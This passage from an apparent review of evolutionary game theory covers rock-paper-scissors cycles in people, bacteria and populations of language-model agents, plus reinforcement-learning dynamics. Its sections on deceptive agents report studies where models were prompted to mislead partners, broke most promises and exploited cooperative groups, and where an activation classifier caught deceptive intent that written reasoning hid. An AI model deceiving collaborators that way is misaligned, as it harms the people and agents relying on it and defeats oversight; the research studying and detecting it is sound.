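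There was also evidence of cycling. In groups that saw the average payoff, a round with many scissors tended to be followed by one with more rock, many rock by more paper, and many paper by more scissors. Players in these groups were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice if it had earned more than the average than if it had earned less. Cycles were harder to find in groups that saw the choices. Players in those groups seemed to switch between ways of responding to the previous round's most common choice, and these responses cycled at a = 2 and a = 4 but not clearly at a = 1.1.

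The payoffs thus had a clearer effect on how far groups strayed from an even split than on whether they cycled. An operator who sees agents rotate through strategies can't infer from that alone that the payoffs are making the swings grow. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with similar games in which groups cycled when players could change their choice at any moment, but cycled little or not at all when they played in separate rounds.

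### Cooperators, defectors and loners among bacteria

Nobody was replaced in the experiments with people, but bacteria reproduce and die out, and one species provides a close match to the loner cycle. In *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity*, Inglis, Biernaskie and colleagues (2016) studied *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases a molecule called pyoverdine to collect iron. Any nearby cell with the right receptor can use the molecule. The cooperators produced pyoverdine, and the defectors used it without producing it. The loners made a different, less efficient type of pyoverdine that the other two could not use.

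Inglis and colleagues tested six natural strains as possible loners, and only one both beat the defectors and lost to the cooperators. In a medium with plenty of iron, where cells don't need pyoverdine, that strain beat both cooperators and defectors, and the loop disappeared. The loop therefore depended on pyoverdine rather than a general difference in growth.

No two of the three strains could coexist. When cooperators and defectors were grown together, for example, defectors displaced the cooperators in eleven of twelve cultures within ten days. Some of these defectors were new mutants that arose from cooperators. When the experimenters added loners, all three strains survived in all twelve cultures for ten days, or about 50 generations, and their shares shifted in the order the theory predicts.

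Although the experimenters shook the cultures, the cells may not have shared pyoverdine equally. In Inglis and colleagues' model, the cycle requires cells to share most of it within small neighbourhoods. Loners then take up places that defectors would otherwise occupy, so a cooperator gets back more of what it releases. Small groups have the same effect in the public goods game. Inglis and colleagues suggest that dense cultures or small patches in the moving liquid may have kept the molecules close to the cells that made them, but they did not establish which.

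Mutation also produced a fourth type of cell, which used the loners' pyoverdine without making any. In six cultures that began with all four types, the new type quickly became rare, and it died out in three of the cultures within five days. The original three types kept cycling. In the model, however, the two kinds of defectors take over when making pyoverdine takes a lot of a cell's resources.

### Bacteria on plates, in flasks and in mice

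A better-known experiment used three strains of *E. coli*. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. Producers killed sensitive cells, sensitive cells grew faster than resistant ones, and resistant cells grew faster than producers, which were slowed further by making the toxin.

On plates, where the bacteria stayed close to where they had grown, all three strains survived the week-long experiment. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and then the producers fell below detectable levels, leaving the resistant strain. The outcome was much the same when the experimenters grew the bacteria on plates but scrambled their positions at each daily transfer, so the loss of fixed neighbours, rather than the liquid, caused the result in the flasks.

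Inglis and colleagues explain that the position of the cells matters because a rare producer benefits from killing its competitors only if its own relatives are close enough to take their place. In a mixed flask, any cell can take the space. The hedger in Guo and colleagues' game has a similar problem in a well-mixed population, and fixed neighbours help it in a similar way.

The evidence from mice that all three strains can coexist is weaker than Szolnoki and colleagues suggest. They write that bacteria in the intestines of mice that shared a cage kept all three strains solely because they could migrate from one mouse to another. The experiment had twelve cages of three mice for each of two toxins, and each mouse in a cage started with a different strain. With the first toxin, the strains replaced one another in the expected order, but the producers had disappeared from all but two cages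 by the seventh week. With the second toxin, resistant bacteria eventually dominated every mouse.

Individual mice lost diversity quickly, cages lost it more slowly, and the whole set of cages lost it most slowly. Dividing a population into small, partly separate groups can therefore delay the loss of a strategy without preventing it. The software company might gain time in the same way by splitting its agents into a few teams and occasionally moving agents between them.

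### Paying to check a partner

Neither the students in Semmann's experiment nor the bacteria could give something up to learn what a partner would do. In *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017) let participants buy better information about what others had done before deciding whom to punish. Most were willing to pay a modest price for it, but almost nobody bought a partial improvement at a lower price. A hedger, by contrast, uses the information to decide whether to cooperate.

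Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) came closer to hedging in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*. Their participants played a trust game in groups of six, with new random pairs in every period. An investor could keep 35 points or give them to a trustee, which raised their value to 100. The trustee then either kept all 100 or returned 45. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every period, and participants played many games.

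In one treatment, investors had no information about the trustee. In another, they saw for free how often the trustee had returned points earlier in the same game. In a third, they could pay 2 points to see this record, and the trustee didn't learn whether they had paid. Six groups went through all three treatments, three starting without information and three with the free record. The table shows how often the investor handed over the points and the trustee returned a share.

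| First treatment | No record | Free record | Record for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 43% | 79% | 80% |
| Free record | 26% | 77% | 50% |

Investors bought the record only about a quarter of the time, yet trust and repayment were significantly more common than when no record existed. Average payoffs were also higher, even after subtracting the price of the records. But participants always played the treatment in which records had a price last, so some of the improvement could reflect what they had learned earlier.

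The decision to buy the record resembles the hedger's. Compared with an investor who always trusts, one who checks pays 2 points every time and saves 35 whenever the trustee would have kept everything. If the record reliably identifies such trustees, checking is worthwhile once they make up more than 2/35 of the population, or about 6%. This is the threshold α/c from the donation game, with a hedging cost of 2 and a loss of 35. In Duffy and colleagues' account of the loop, nobody would need to check if all trustees repaid, but if investors trusted them without checking, trustees would have a strong incentive to keep the money.

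From this reasoning, they derived a steady mix in which investors buy the record 56% of the time and about 94% of trustees repay. They did not test for cycles. The game also differs from hedging in that only investors can check, and they see a record of past behaviour, not the trustee's strategy. An investor who distrusts the trustee keeps a safe 35 points, and so is partly a hedger and partly a loner.

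The six groups differed widely in how often they checked. In one, investors bought the record only 1% of the time, and trustees still repaid 99% of investments. In a hedger cycle, defectors should start to spread at this point. That group played only 32 periods with the record for sale, too few to show whether trust would have lasted.

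## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers have also put populations of language-model agents under selection. In the experiments described here, the models' weights stay fixed, and selection changes only how many agents use each model or set of instructions. As of December 2026, no such published experiment appears to report a three-way cycle. But several report what each type of agent earned against the others, so one can check whether the payoffs contain a loop.

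In a large population, a rare newcomer spreads if it earns more against the residents than they earn against each other. In a loop of three types, each type has to displace one of the other two, so a payoff table has no such loop if one of its types can displace neither.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents

An early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), used a game of giving called the Donor Game. Some populations developed norms that favoured cooperative agents, but all agents in a population ran on the same model.

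In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. ChatGPT-4o then turned the strategies into programs. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, with the classic payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent had a fixed attitude and, for every match, drew one of the 25 programs for that attitude at random. The population evolved by a Moran process until all agents had the same attitude. When the three attitudes began in equal numbers and there was no noise, aggressive agents took over in at most 19% of runs.

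Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model was tested with three styles of prompt, making twelve settings. Each population had twelve agents, and each condition had 500 runs. Some populations began with four agents of each attitude, others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. In the noisy conditions, each action had a 10% chance of being reversed. In *Not a Monolith*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) then tested four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents.

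| Starting population | Expected by chance | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, no noise | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| Equal numbers, noise | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| Aggressive majority, no noise | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| Aggressive majority, noise | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

With equal numbers and no noise, cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in ten of the first twelve settings. This is weaker evidence for cooperation than it seems, because cooperative and neutral agents behaved almost identically and luck often decided which won. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, each won 49% of runs. With the Chinese models, cooperative agents were the most frequent winners in six of twelve settings, or nine when a different model translated a tenth of the strategies into programs. The lack of aggressive victories is the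 more reliable result. Even in the first study, where aggressive agents won 77% of the time, they made up two-thirds of the starting population, so chance alone would have produced 67%.

### Cooperative agents that already retaliate

The payoffs explain why aggressive agents did so poorly. The table shows the average payoff per round in the first study, with the standard prompt and no noise.

| Model | Aggressive agent facing cooperative | Cooperative agents together | Cooperative agent facing aggressive | Aggressive agents together |
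|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.89 | 2.98 | 1.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.24 | 3.00 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.08 | 3.00 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

In all 24 settings across Zúñiga Bolívar's two studies, an aggressive newcomer earns less from cooperative agents than they earn from each other, so it cannot spread among them. In 17 of those settings, a single cooperative newcomer can spread among aggressive agents, though sometimes its advantage is tiny.

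Unlike cooperators in the donation game, these cooperative agents don't always cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative agents cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive agents in only 3% of rounds. The rate with aggressive agents was 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willis and colleagues had already noticed that both the cooperative and the neutral strategies mostly followed some form of tit-for-tat. In effect, these agents are hedgers with a hedging cost of zero, except that they learn about a partner from its moves and can lose something in the first round.

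Their 2025 tables include every pairing, so they can be fully checked for a rock-paper-scissors loop. In all six noiseless tables, aggressive agents earn less against cooperative agents than cooperative agents earn with each other, and less against neutral agents than neutral agents earn with each other. None of the six tables contains a loop, because aggressive agents can't displace either of the other types.

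Zúñiga Bolívar's payoff tables omit neutral agents' payoffs, so in principle aggressive agents might displace neutral ones, which might displace cooperative ones. The cooperation rates rule this out for the standard prompt, where neutral agents cooperated with each other at least 88% of the time. For the other prompts, it is unlikely but not ruled out.

A full hedger cycle would need one more type of agent and a fee. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated. They earned 1.004 per round against cooperative agents, which earned 0.999. Those are the payoffs if the aggressor exploits its partner in the first round and both defect in the other 999.

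This population's payoffs would match those in the cycle that Toupo, Rand and Strogatz studied if it also had unconditional cooperators and if watching a partner's moves lowered a retaliating agent's payoff by 0.04 per round. Retaliating agents would then outscore aggressive agents once they made up about 2% of an otherwise aggressive population.

Noise might put tit-for-tat players at a disadvantage to unconditional cooperators, as a fee for playing tit-for-tat would, because it sets off long retaliations between tit-for-tat players that unconditional cooperators avoid. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, noise increased victories by aggressive agents in all twelve settings with equal numbers of each type, but it could not start a cycle because the population did not include unconditional cooperators as a separate type.

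### Why these runs could not show a lasting cycle

Even with the right payoffs, the experiments would not have revealed a lasting cycle. Each new agent copied its parent's attitude exactly, so, as Willis and colleagues point out, an attitude that died out could never return. Each run ended when only one attitude remained. The reported result is which attitude won, so a population that cycled before settling on one attitude would look the same as one that settled without cycling.

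Twelve agents would also be too few, because in the neutral rock-paper-scissors model a population of that size loses one of its three strategies, on average, before it completes one cycle.

Selection also could not change what "cooperative" meant, because every cooperative agent drew from the same 25 programs. An unconditional cooperator among those programs could not spread at the expense of programs that retaliated. In the software company, copying whole prompts would allow this kind of change, because a successful agent's successors would inherit its particular way of dealing with colleagues.

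*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to this. It put OpenAI and Gemini models in tournaments with ten conventional strategies, including tit-for-tat, and one tournament added mutation. Gemini would retaliate and was "prepared to exploit over-cooperators". That combination would work against a hedger cycle by keeping unconditional cooperators from spreading, as win-stay, lose-shift does.

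### Deceptive agents in pairs

The agents in those tournaments could judge a partner only by its moves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) let agents send each other messages, which could be false. Each agent was a copy of Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, with one of three personas. Neutral agents only maximised their payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit others, and deceptive agents were told to mislead others for their own benefit.

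Pairs played 30 rounds of the same prisoner's dilemma, and each action had a 10% chance of being reversed. Every pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The published payoff matrix is:

| | Neutral | Deceptive | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The matrix isn't labeled to show whether the agents could send messages, but it fits the results with messages. In each column, benevolent agents earn the most and deceptive agents the least, so under the replicator equation benevolent agents take over from any mix that includes them, and deceptive agents disappear. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this pattern for the games with messages. Without messages, they found that a population of neutral agents was usually stable and that deceptive agents could sometimes also persist.

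The matrix contains no cycle. Benevolent agents displace both other types, neutral agents displace deceptive ones, and deceptive agents displace neither. The displacement of neutral agents by benevolent ones is uncertain, because it depends on a difference of 0.01 estimated from a few games. To allow for such uncertainty, Tirapongprasert and colleagues recalculated the matrix 2,000 times from random resamples of the games. A population of benevolent agents was stable in 70% of the resamples.

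The resampling also tests for the loop. If each of three types could invade the next when rare, there would have to be a balance point with all three present, and the population would circle it. Only 0.05% of the resampled matrices with messages had such a point. Without messages, 4.6% did, but it was a saddle, which draws populations in from some directions and pushes them away in others without making them circle.

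Benevolent agents took over the population, but they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, even with messages, and their play most resembled a strict form of tit-for-tat. They earned only 1.90 per round, compared with 2.33 for the population of neutral agents they replaced. A developer who tracked only the share of benevolent agents would see it rise and miss the fall in average payoffs.

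The messages were a poor way to identify deceivers. When a deceptive agent promised to cooperate, it broke its promise 84% of the time. Its partner could learn almost nothing about its next move from its messages, but could learn quite a lot from those of neutral and benevolent agents. In the software company, a hedger would have the same problem if it relied on a colleague's claim to have tested a script.

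A more intrusive check worked better. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Among rounds in which deceptive agents promised to cooperate, the classifier scored every round in which the agent intended to defect above every round in which it did not. The agents' written reasoning did not reveal the difference. However, the test included few honest promises, only 25 in 1,261 rounds. Ordinary agents also have no access to a partner's activations, so only an operator that runs the model itself could provide this check.

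### Deceptive agents in groups

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested the three personas in a public goods game, where retaliation works less well. Four agents shared an orchard, and in each round every agent either harvested apples or removed waste. The harvesters divided the apples among themselves, and the cleaners got nothing. The waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two agents typically had to clean each round to keep it from growing.

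One agent of one type joined three residents of another. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, with messages | Newcomer, no messages | Each resident, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 7.13 | 1.38 | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 7.87 | 1.21 | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Benevolent among deceptive | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.86 | 2.64 |
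| Neutral among deceptive | 0.90 | 3.45 | 0.85 | 2.51 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.17 | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| Neutral among benevolent | 1.50 | 2.39 | 4.03 | 1.72 |

In this experiment, deceivers do invade. When agents could send messages, a deceiver in a group of benevolent agents earned about five times as much as each of the others. Deceivers had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the other agents did more of the cleaning. Messages had helped honest agents in pairs, but they made exploitation more profitable in groups.

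Neither of the other two types outscored the deceivers when it joined them, so the cycle lacks its last step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a retaliating agent can punish one partner and still cooperate with others, but in the orchard, an agent that stops cleaning harms everyone, including the other cleaners. The agents also could not expel a deceiver, as excluders do, or stay out for a fixed payoff, as loners do. If the software company's agents all had to maintain a shared set of tests, hedgers would face this problem too.

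These figures compare agents within the same group, which can be misleading, as with Simpson's paradox in public goods games with loners. In a large population, deceivers have an advantage only if their payoff of 7.13 exceeds what benevolent agents earn in groups without deceivers. It almost certainly does, because no mixed group earned more than 11.50 in total, or 2.88 per agent.

It is less certain whether benevolent agents could invade a population of deceivers. A benevolent agent among three deceivers earned 0.79, and four deceivers together might earn even less if they let the waste build up. If so, benevolent agents could spread in a large population of deceivers, despite earning the least in their own groups. But each type would then invade the other, and the likely result would be a mix of the two rather than a three-way cycle.

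### Agents that read each other's programs

The hedger in Guo and colleagues' model learns a partner's strategy before it moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) is the closest test with language models. Its agents submitted programs to play for them, and each program received the opponent's source code as input. Between rounds of programming, agents could also read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

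All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Taking any coin earns a point, but taking one of the opponent's colour also reduces the opponent's score by two. For each game, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten independent series of ten programming rounds and used the average payoffs in the replicator equation.

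In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every mix of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population made up entirely of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one made up entirely of deceptive agents, so the starting mix decided which type won. Neither game produced a cycle, because each had at least one type that small numbers of the others could not displace once it had taken over.

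Agents lost no payoff by reading a program, so the experiment left out the loss of payoff from hedging that allows cooperators to displace hedgers. It also had no agents that always cooperated. The cooperative agents often wrote programs to defend against the opponent's previous program.

Even without a fee, the programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first programming round and much less afterwards. The agents had mostly switched from checking the code during play to adjusting between rounds, and more than 90% of later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. An agent that adjusts only between rounds would react one round late to an opponent that changed its program at the last moment.

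Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner separately tested how well models understand such code by asking them whether each of 239 programs would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. Kimi-K2 was right 80% of the time when it answered directly and 87% when it reasoned step by step. For Mistral Small, a smaller model, reasoning raised accuracy from 40% to 80%. Reasoning uses extra tokens, so paying a larger fee does improve the information here, unlike with the useless code checks described earlier.

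An 87% accurate check would still make it harder for hedgers to return once defectors have taken over. If hedgers in the donation game with B = 3, c = 1 and a hedging cost of 0.1 misjudge every type of partner 13% of the time, a hedger earns 0.87 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.64 against another hedger. Against a defector it loses 0.23, and the defector gains 0.39 from its mistakes. To outscore the defectors, hedgers then need to make up about 16% of the population, compared with 5% when the check is always right. Among twenty agents, about four would have to start as hedgers instead of two.

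### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved from pairs to larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, then turned them into programs. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games: a public goods game, a game with a minimum number of contributors, and a game with a shared resource that overuse can destroy.

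Willis and colleagues simulated a population of 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude for an assistant. The assistants played in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with a random peer and copied that peer's model and attitude with a probability set by the Fermi rule with β = 1. The researchers rescaled payoffs to between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible difference would lead a user to copy only 73% of the time. Selfish assistants nevertheless came to dominate in larger groups, and overall payoffs were low.

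In the public goods game, the group received two units for every unit contributed and divided them equally. For each unit, a contributor got back half a unit in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Programs could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones, so they could respond to the overall level of cooperation but could not single out a defector.

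There was also no third attitude that could respond differently. The population contained six combinations of model and attitude, so three of them could in principle have formed a cycle, but the larger groups settled on selfish combinations. The contrast with the two-player experiments fits what happened in the orchard, since retaliation protects cooperation between two agents but becomes ineffective when its effects fall on a whole group.

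### Agents that respond too little

A hedger has to change its behaviour when its partner does. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that language models often do this badly. They tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a collective-risk game. Six players each began with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions totalled less than 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

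The group reaches the target exactly if every player contributes 2 per round. Four of the five models contributed about this much at every positive level of risk, p. Four of the five also contributed when p was zero, although contributions could not help anyone in that case.

In one test, a model played with five scripted partners. The target was out of reach if the partners always contributed 0, and they reached it without help if they always contributed 4. The best response in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so in any of 500 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 did adjust in the right direction, contributing about 8 units with partners that gave nothing and 21 with partners that gave their fair share. Qwen3-235B did the opposite of what a hedger would do, contributing 30 units in the first case and 18 in the second.

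Huynh and colleagues then treated each model as a strategy and grouped every pair of models in all possible proportions. They used the resulting payoffs to simulate selection, again with the Fermi rule at β = 1, and added rare mutations from one model to another. The mutations kept any model from disappearing for good, so a cycle could have continued. The table shows which model the population used most often in the long run, and for what share of the time.

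| Risk of catastrophe p | 6 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen3-235B, 89% | Qwen3-235B, nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | Qwen3-235B, 66% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | Qwen3-235B, 47% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly 100% |

The full set of takeover probabilities allows the most thorough test for loops in this literature. A newcomer has an advantage if its chance of taking over exceeds that of a neutral newcomer, which is 1/6 or 1/30 here, depending on population size. The five models form ten possible trios, and none is a loop at any of the three risk levels in either population size. There are no loops of four or five models either.

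At a risk of 0.9 with 30 agents, the models can be ranked so that each displaces every model below it. From top to bottom, the order is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. None of the lower models displaces Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle.

The order depends on the number of agents because of how groups form. With six agents, everyone plays in the same group, and whoever contributes least always earns the most. Qwen3-235B often contributed nothing in the last round, which could make the whole group miss its target. At a risk of 0.9, one Qwen3-235B agent among five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents earned 9.5 on average, while each of the others earned 9.2. The Qwen3-235B agent therefore earned slightly more than the rest of its group, but less than half of the 20 that each agent would have earned in a group of six Gemini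 3.5 Flash-Lite agents.

With 30 agents, most Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents are in other groups and still earn 20, so they outscore the newcomer. The winner changes once the population reaches seven or eight agents. If the software company ranked its agents only within one team, it could therefore favour those that caused their team to fail. Ranking them across several teams would remove much of that advantage.

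Huynh and colleagues measured these payoffs with a single prompt and only ten games per mixture. The models also ran with fixed instructions, so mutation could bring back any of the five but could not produce a better response to careless partners. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which the prompts evolved. Selection among individuals led to widespread defection, while selection between groups kept the prompts prosocial.

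### Reactions, units and languages

Cycles can also arise without copying. In the student experiments with rock-paper-scissors, groups cycled because players reacted to their own wins and losses. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against each other and themselves, with 50 rounds per pairing. In 63 of 126 model runs, the next choice depended significantly on the previous result, as it did for 36 of 90 people. This kind of reaction can make a population cycle, but the models played in pairs, so the experiment does not show whether a larger group would cycle.

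Any payoff table for language models also depends on how the experimenter describes the game. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes only the speed of the replicator equation. Han, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), using five commercial models, ten payoff scales and five languages. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, 10,000 games in total.

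Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the payoffs, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect varied with the language of the prompt. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told to be selfish than if told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told to be cooperative.

Han and colleagues did not put the agents under selection, but their result limits how far the loop tests generalise. If changing the payoff units changes how often agents cooperate, it also changes what they earn from each other, which could create or remove a step in a loop. A company that measured its agents' payoffs in dollars and then switched to cents might have to repeat the test.

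## Whether trained agents follow the same dynamics

Selection among fixed models changes how many agents use each strategy. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions with high rewards become more likely. In the software company, a careless agent could become careful without anyone replacing it. The hedger theory applies to trained agents if learning changes the probabilities of an agent's actions in the same way that copying changes the shares of strategies in a population, as it does in one simple case.

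### How reinforcement can act like selection

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a learning rule from psychology. An agent chooses among a few actions, picking action i with probability x_i. After choosing action i and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, it raises x_i by ηr(1 − x_i) and lowers the probability x_j of every other action j by ηr × x_j. The step size η determines how much the agent learns from one round.

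Suppose an agent in the donation game cooperates half the time and its partner always cooperates. The payoffs run from −1 to 3, so the agent adds 1 and divides by 4 to get rewards between 0 and 1. Cooperating then earns 0.75 and defecting earns 1. With η = 0.01, a round of cooperation raises the probability of cooperating by 0.00375, and a round of defection lowers it by 0.005. Each happens half the time, so the probability falls by 0.000625 per round on average.

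In general, an action gains when the agent chooses it and loses when the agent chooses anything else. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives

average change in x_i = ηx_i(r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the average reward for action i and r̄ is the average over all the agent's choices. Apart from η, this is the replicator equation, with probabilities inside one agent in place of shares of a population.

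Any single round can still push the agent the wrong way, because this rule reinforces every action that earns anything. If the steps are tiny, the agent plays many rounds before its probabilities change much, so the luck averages out. Börgers and Sarin proved that in this limit the learning process converges to the replicator equation. With larger steps, an agent can become nearly certain of one action by luck and stop trying the others, much as one strategy can take over a small population by chance.

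Two learners correspond to two populations that adapt to each other. The balance point in the hedger's donation game is still unstable in this case. If both learners start with the same probabilities, they follow the one-population path exactly, spiralling outwards until both defect. If they start near the balance point with different probabilities, the same calculation as before shows that the differences between them shrink while their shared deviations from the balance point grow.

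### Where training departs from the replicator equation

Language models usually learn by policy-gradient methods, which change the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that even in a simple model with one parameter per option, the resulting dynamics only resemble the replicator equation. They match it exactly under the natural gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the options' probabilities change.

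The difference matters most for rare behaviour. Let x be the probability of an action that earns Δ more than the only alternative. Under the replicator equation, x grows at a rate of x(1 − x)Δ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives a rate proportional to 2x²(1 − x)²Δ for a standard policy-gradient method. The table shows how long x takes to reach 50% if Δ is 1.

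| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 units of time | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

Under Börgers and Sarin's rule, a successful try adds about as much to a rare action's probability as to a fairly common one's. In a policy-gradient method, a successful try shifts a parameter, and the same shift adds far less to a tiny probability than to a moderate one. An agent trained this way that had nearly stopped checking its colleagues' scripts would therefore take much longer to start again. The habit would also take longer to become that rare, because a downward shift also changes a small probability less.

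Exploration, which makes agents keep trying actions that look inferior, plays the role of mutation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes how researchers extended Börgers and Sarin's link to Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action, and found that exploration can change which rest points are stable. In a common model of Q-learning, exploration adds the term

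−τx_i(ln x_i − average of ln x over the agent's choices)

to the replicator equation, which pulls the probabilities towards equality. In Mobilia's version of rock-paper-scissors, where a loser loses ε and a winner gains 1, this pull cancels the outward spiral at τ = (ε − 1)/6. With more exploration, identical learners settle on an even mix. With less, they keep cycling, and no action disappears.

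Börgers and Sarin's agent has a separate probability for each action and faces only one game. A neural network also departs from the theory because it uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning one game can change how it plays another. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which training on a curriculum of games reduced language-model agents' payoffs by over 27% compared with no training. The curriculum began with games in which defection is the equilibrium, and the agents applied what they learned there to games where cooperation could have worked.

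### Play that circles while its average settles

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. Under these rules, each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned so far. It favours the actions with the highest totals, but a penalty keeps it from committing to one too quickly.

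Such a player has low regret, a standard measure of how much more the best single action would have earned on average in hindsight. In continuous time, regret falls at least as fast as 1/t. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, low regret also means the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium, though they may never play that equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, play almost always keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. They showed that the learning process preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoff differences, so a set of different starting points can never shrink to a single point. They also found a quantity, similar to a distance from equilibrium, that stays constant along each path and so keeps the payoff differences within bounds.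 By a theorem of Henri Poincaré, a process with both properties must keep returning near its starting point. Play in a zero-sum game converges only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses a single action.

In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Over a long period each player shows heads half the time, but during some stretches one of them may show heads 90% of the time. The software company could similarly find that its agents tested half of their scripts over a year, even though they tested nearly all of them in some months and almost none in others.

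This theorem assumes that players learn continuously. If a player instead learns in steps of fixed size, each step follows a straight line while the orbit curves, so the player lands slightly outside the orbit and the swings grow.

The theorem also doesn't cover the hedger's donation game, which is not zero-sum because each act of cooperation adds to the total payoff. A more relevant result, by Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull, is that a set of strategies attracts nearby learners if no player can gain by switching to a strategy outside it. In the hedger game, defection on its own is such a set. *What preferences can - and cannot - predict in multi-agent online learning* (2026) discusses their result and describes the long-run behaviour of learning as still poorly understood in games that lack a special structure such as zero-sum payoffs. No general theorem therefore guarantees that trained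 agents will cycle through cooperation.

### How machine learning has tried to stop cycles

Researchers who train agents to win games have usually treated cycles as an obstacle. In self-play, an agent trains against its own latest version. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this method relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so self-play can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without making progress.

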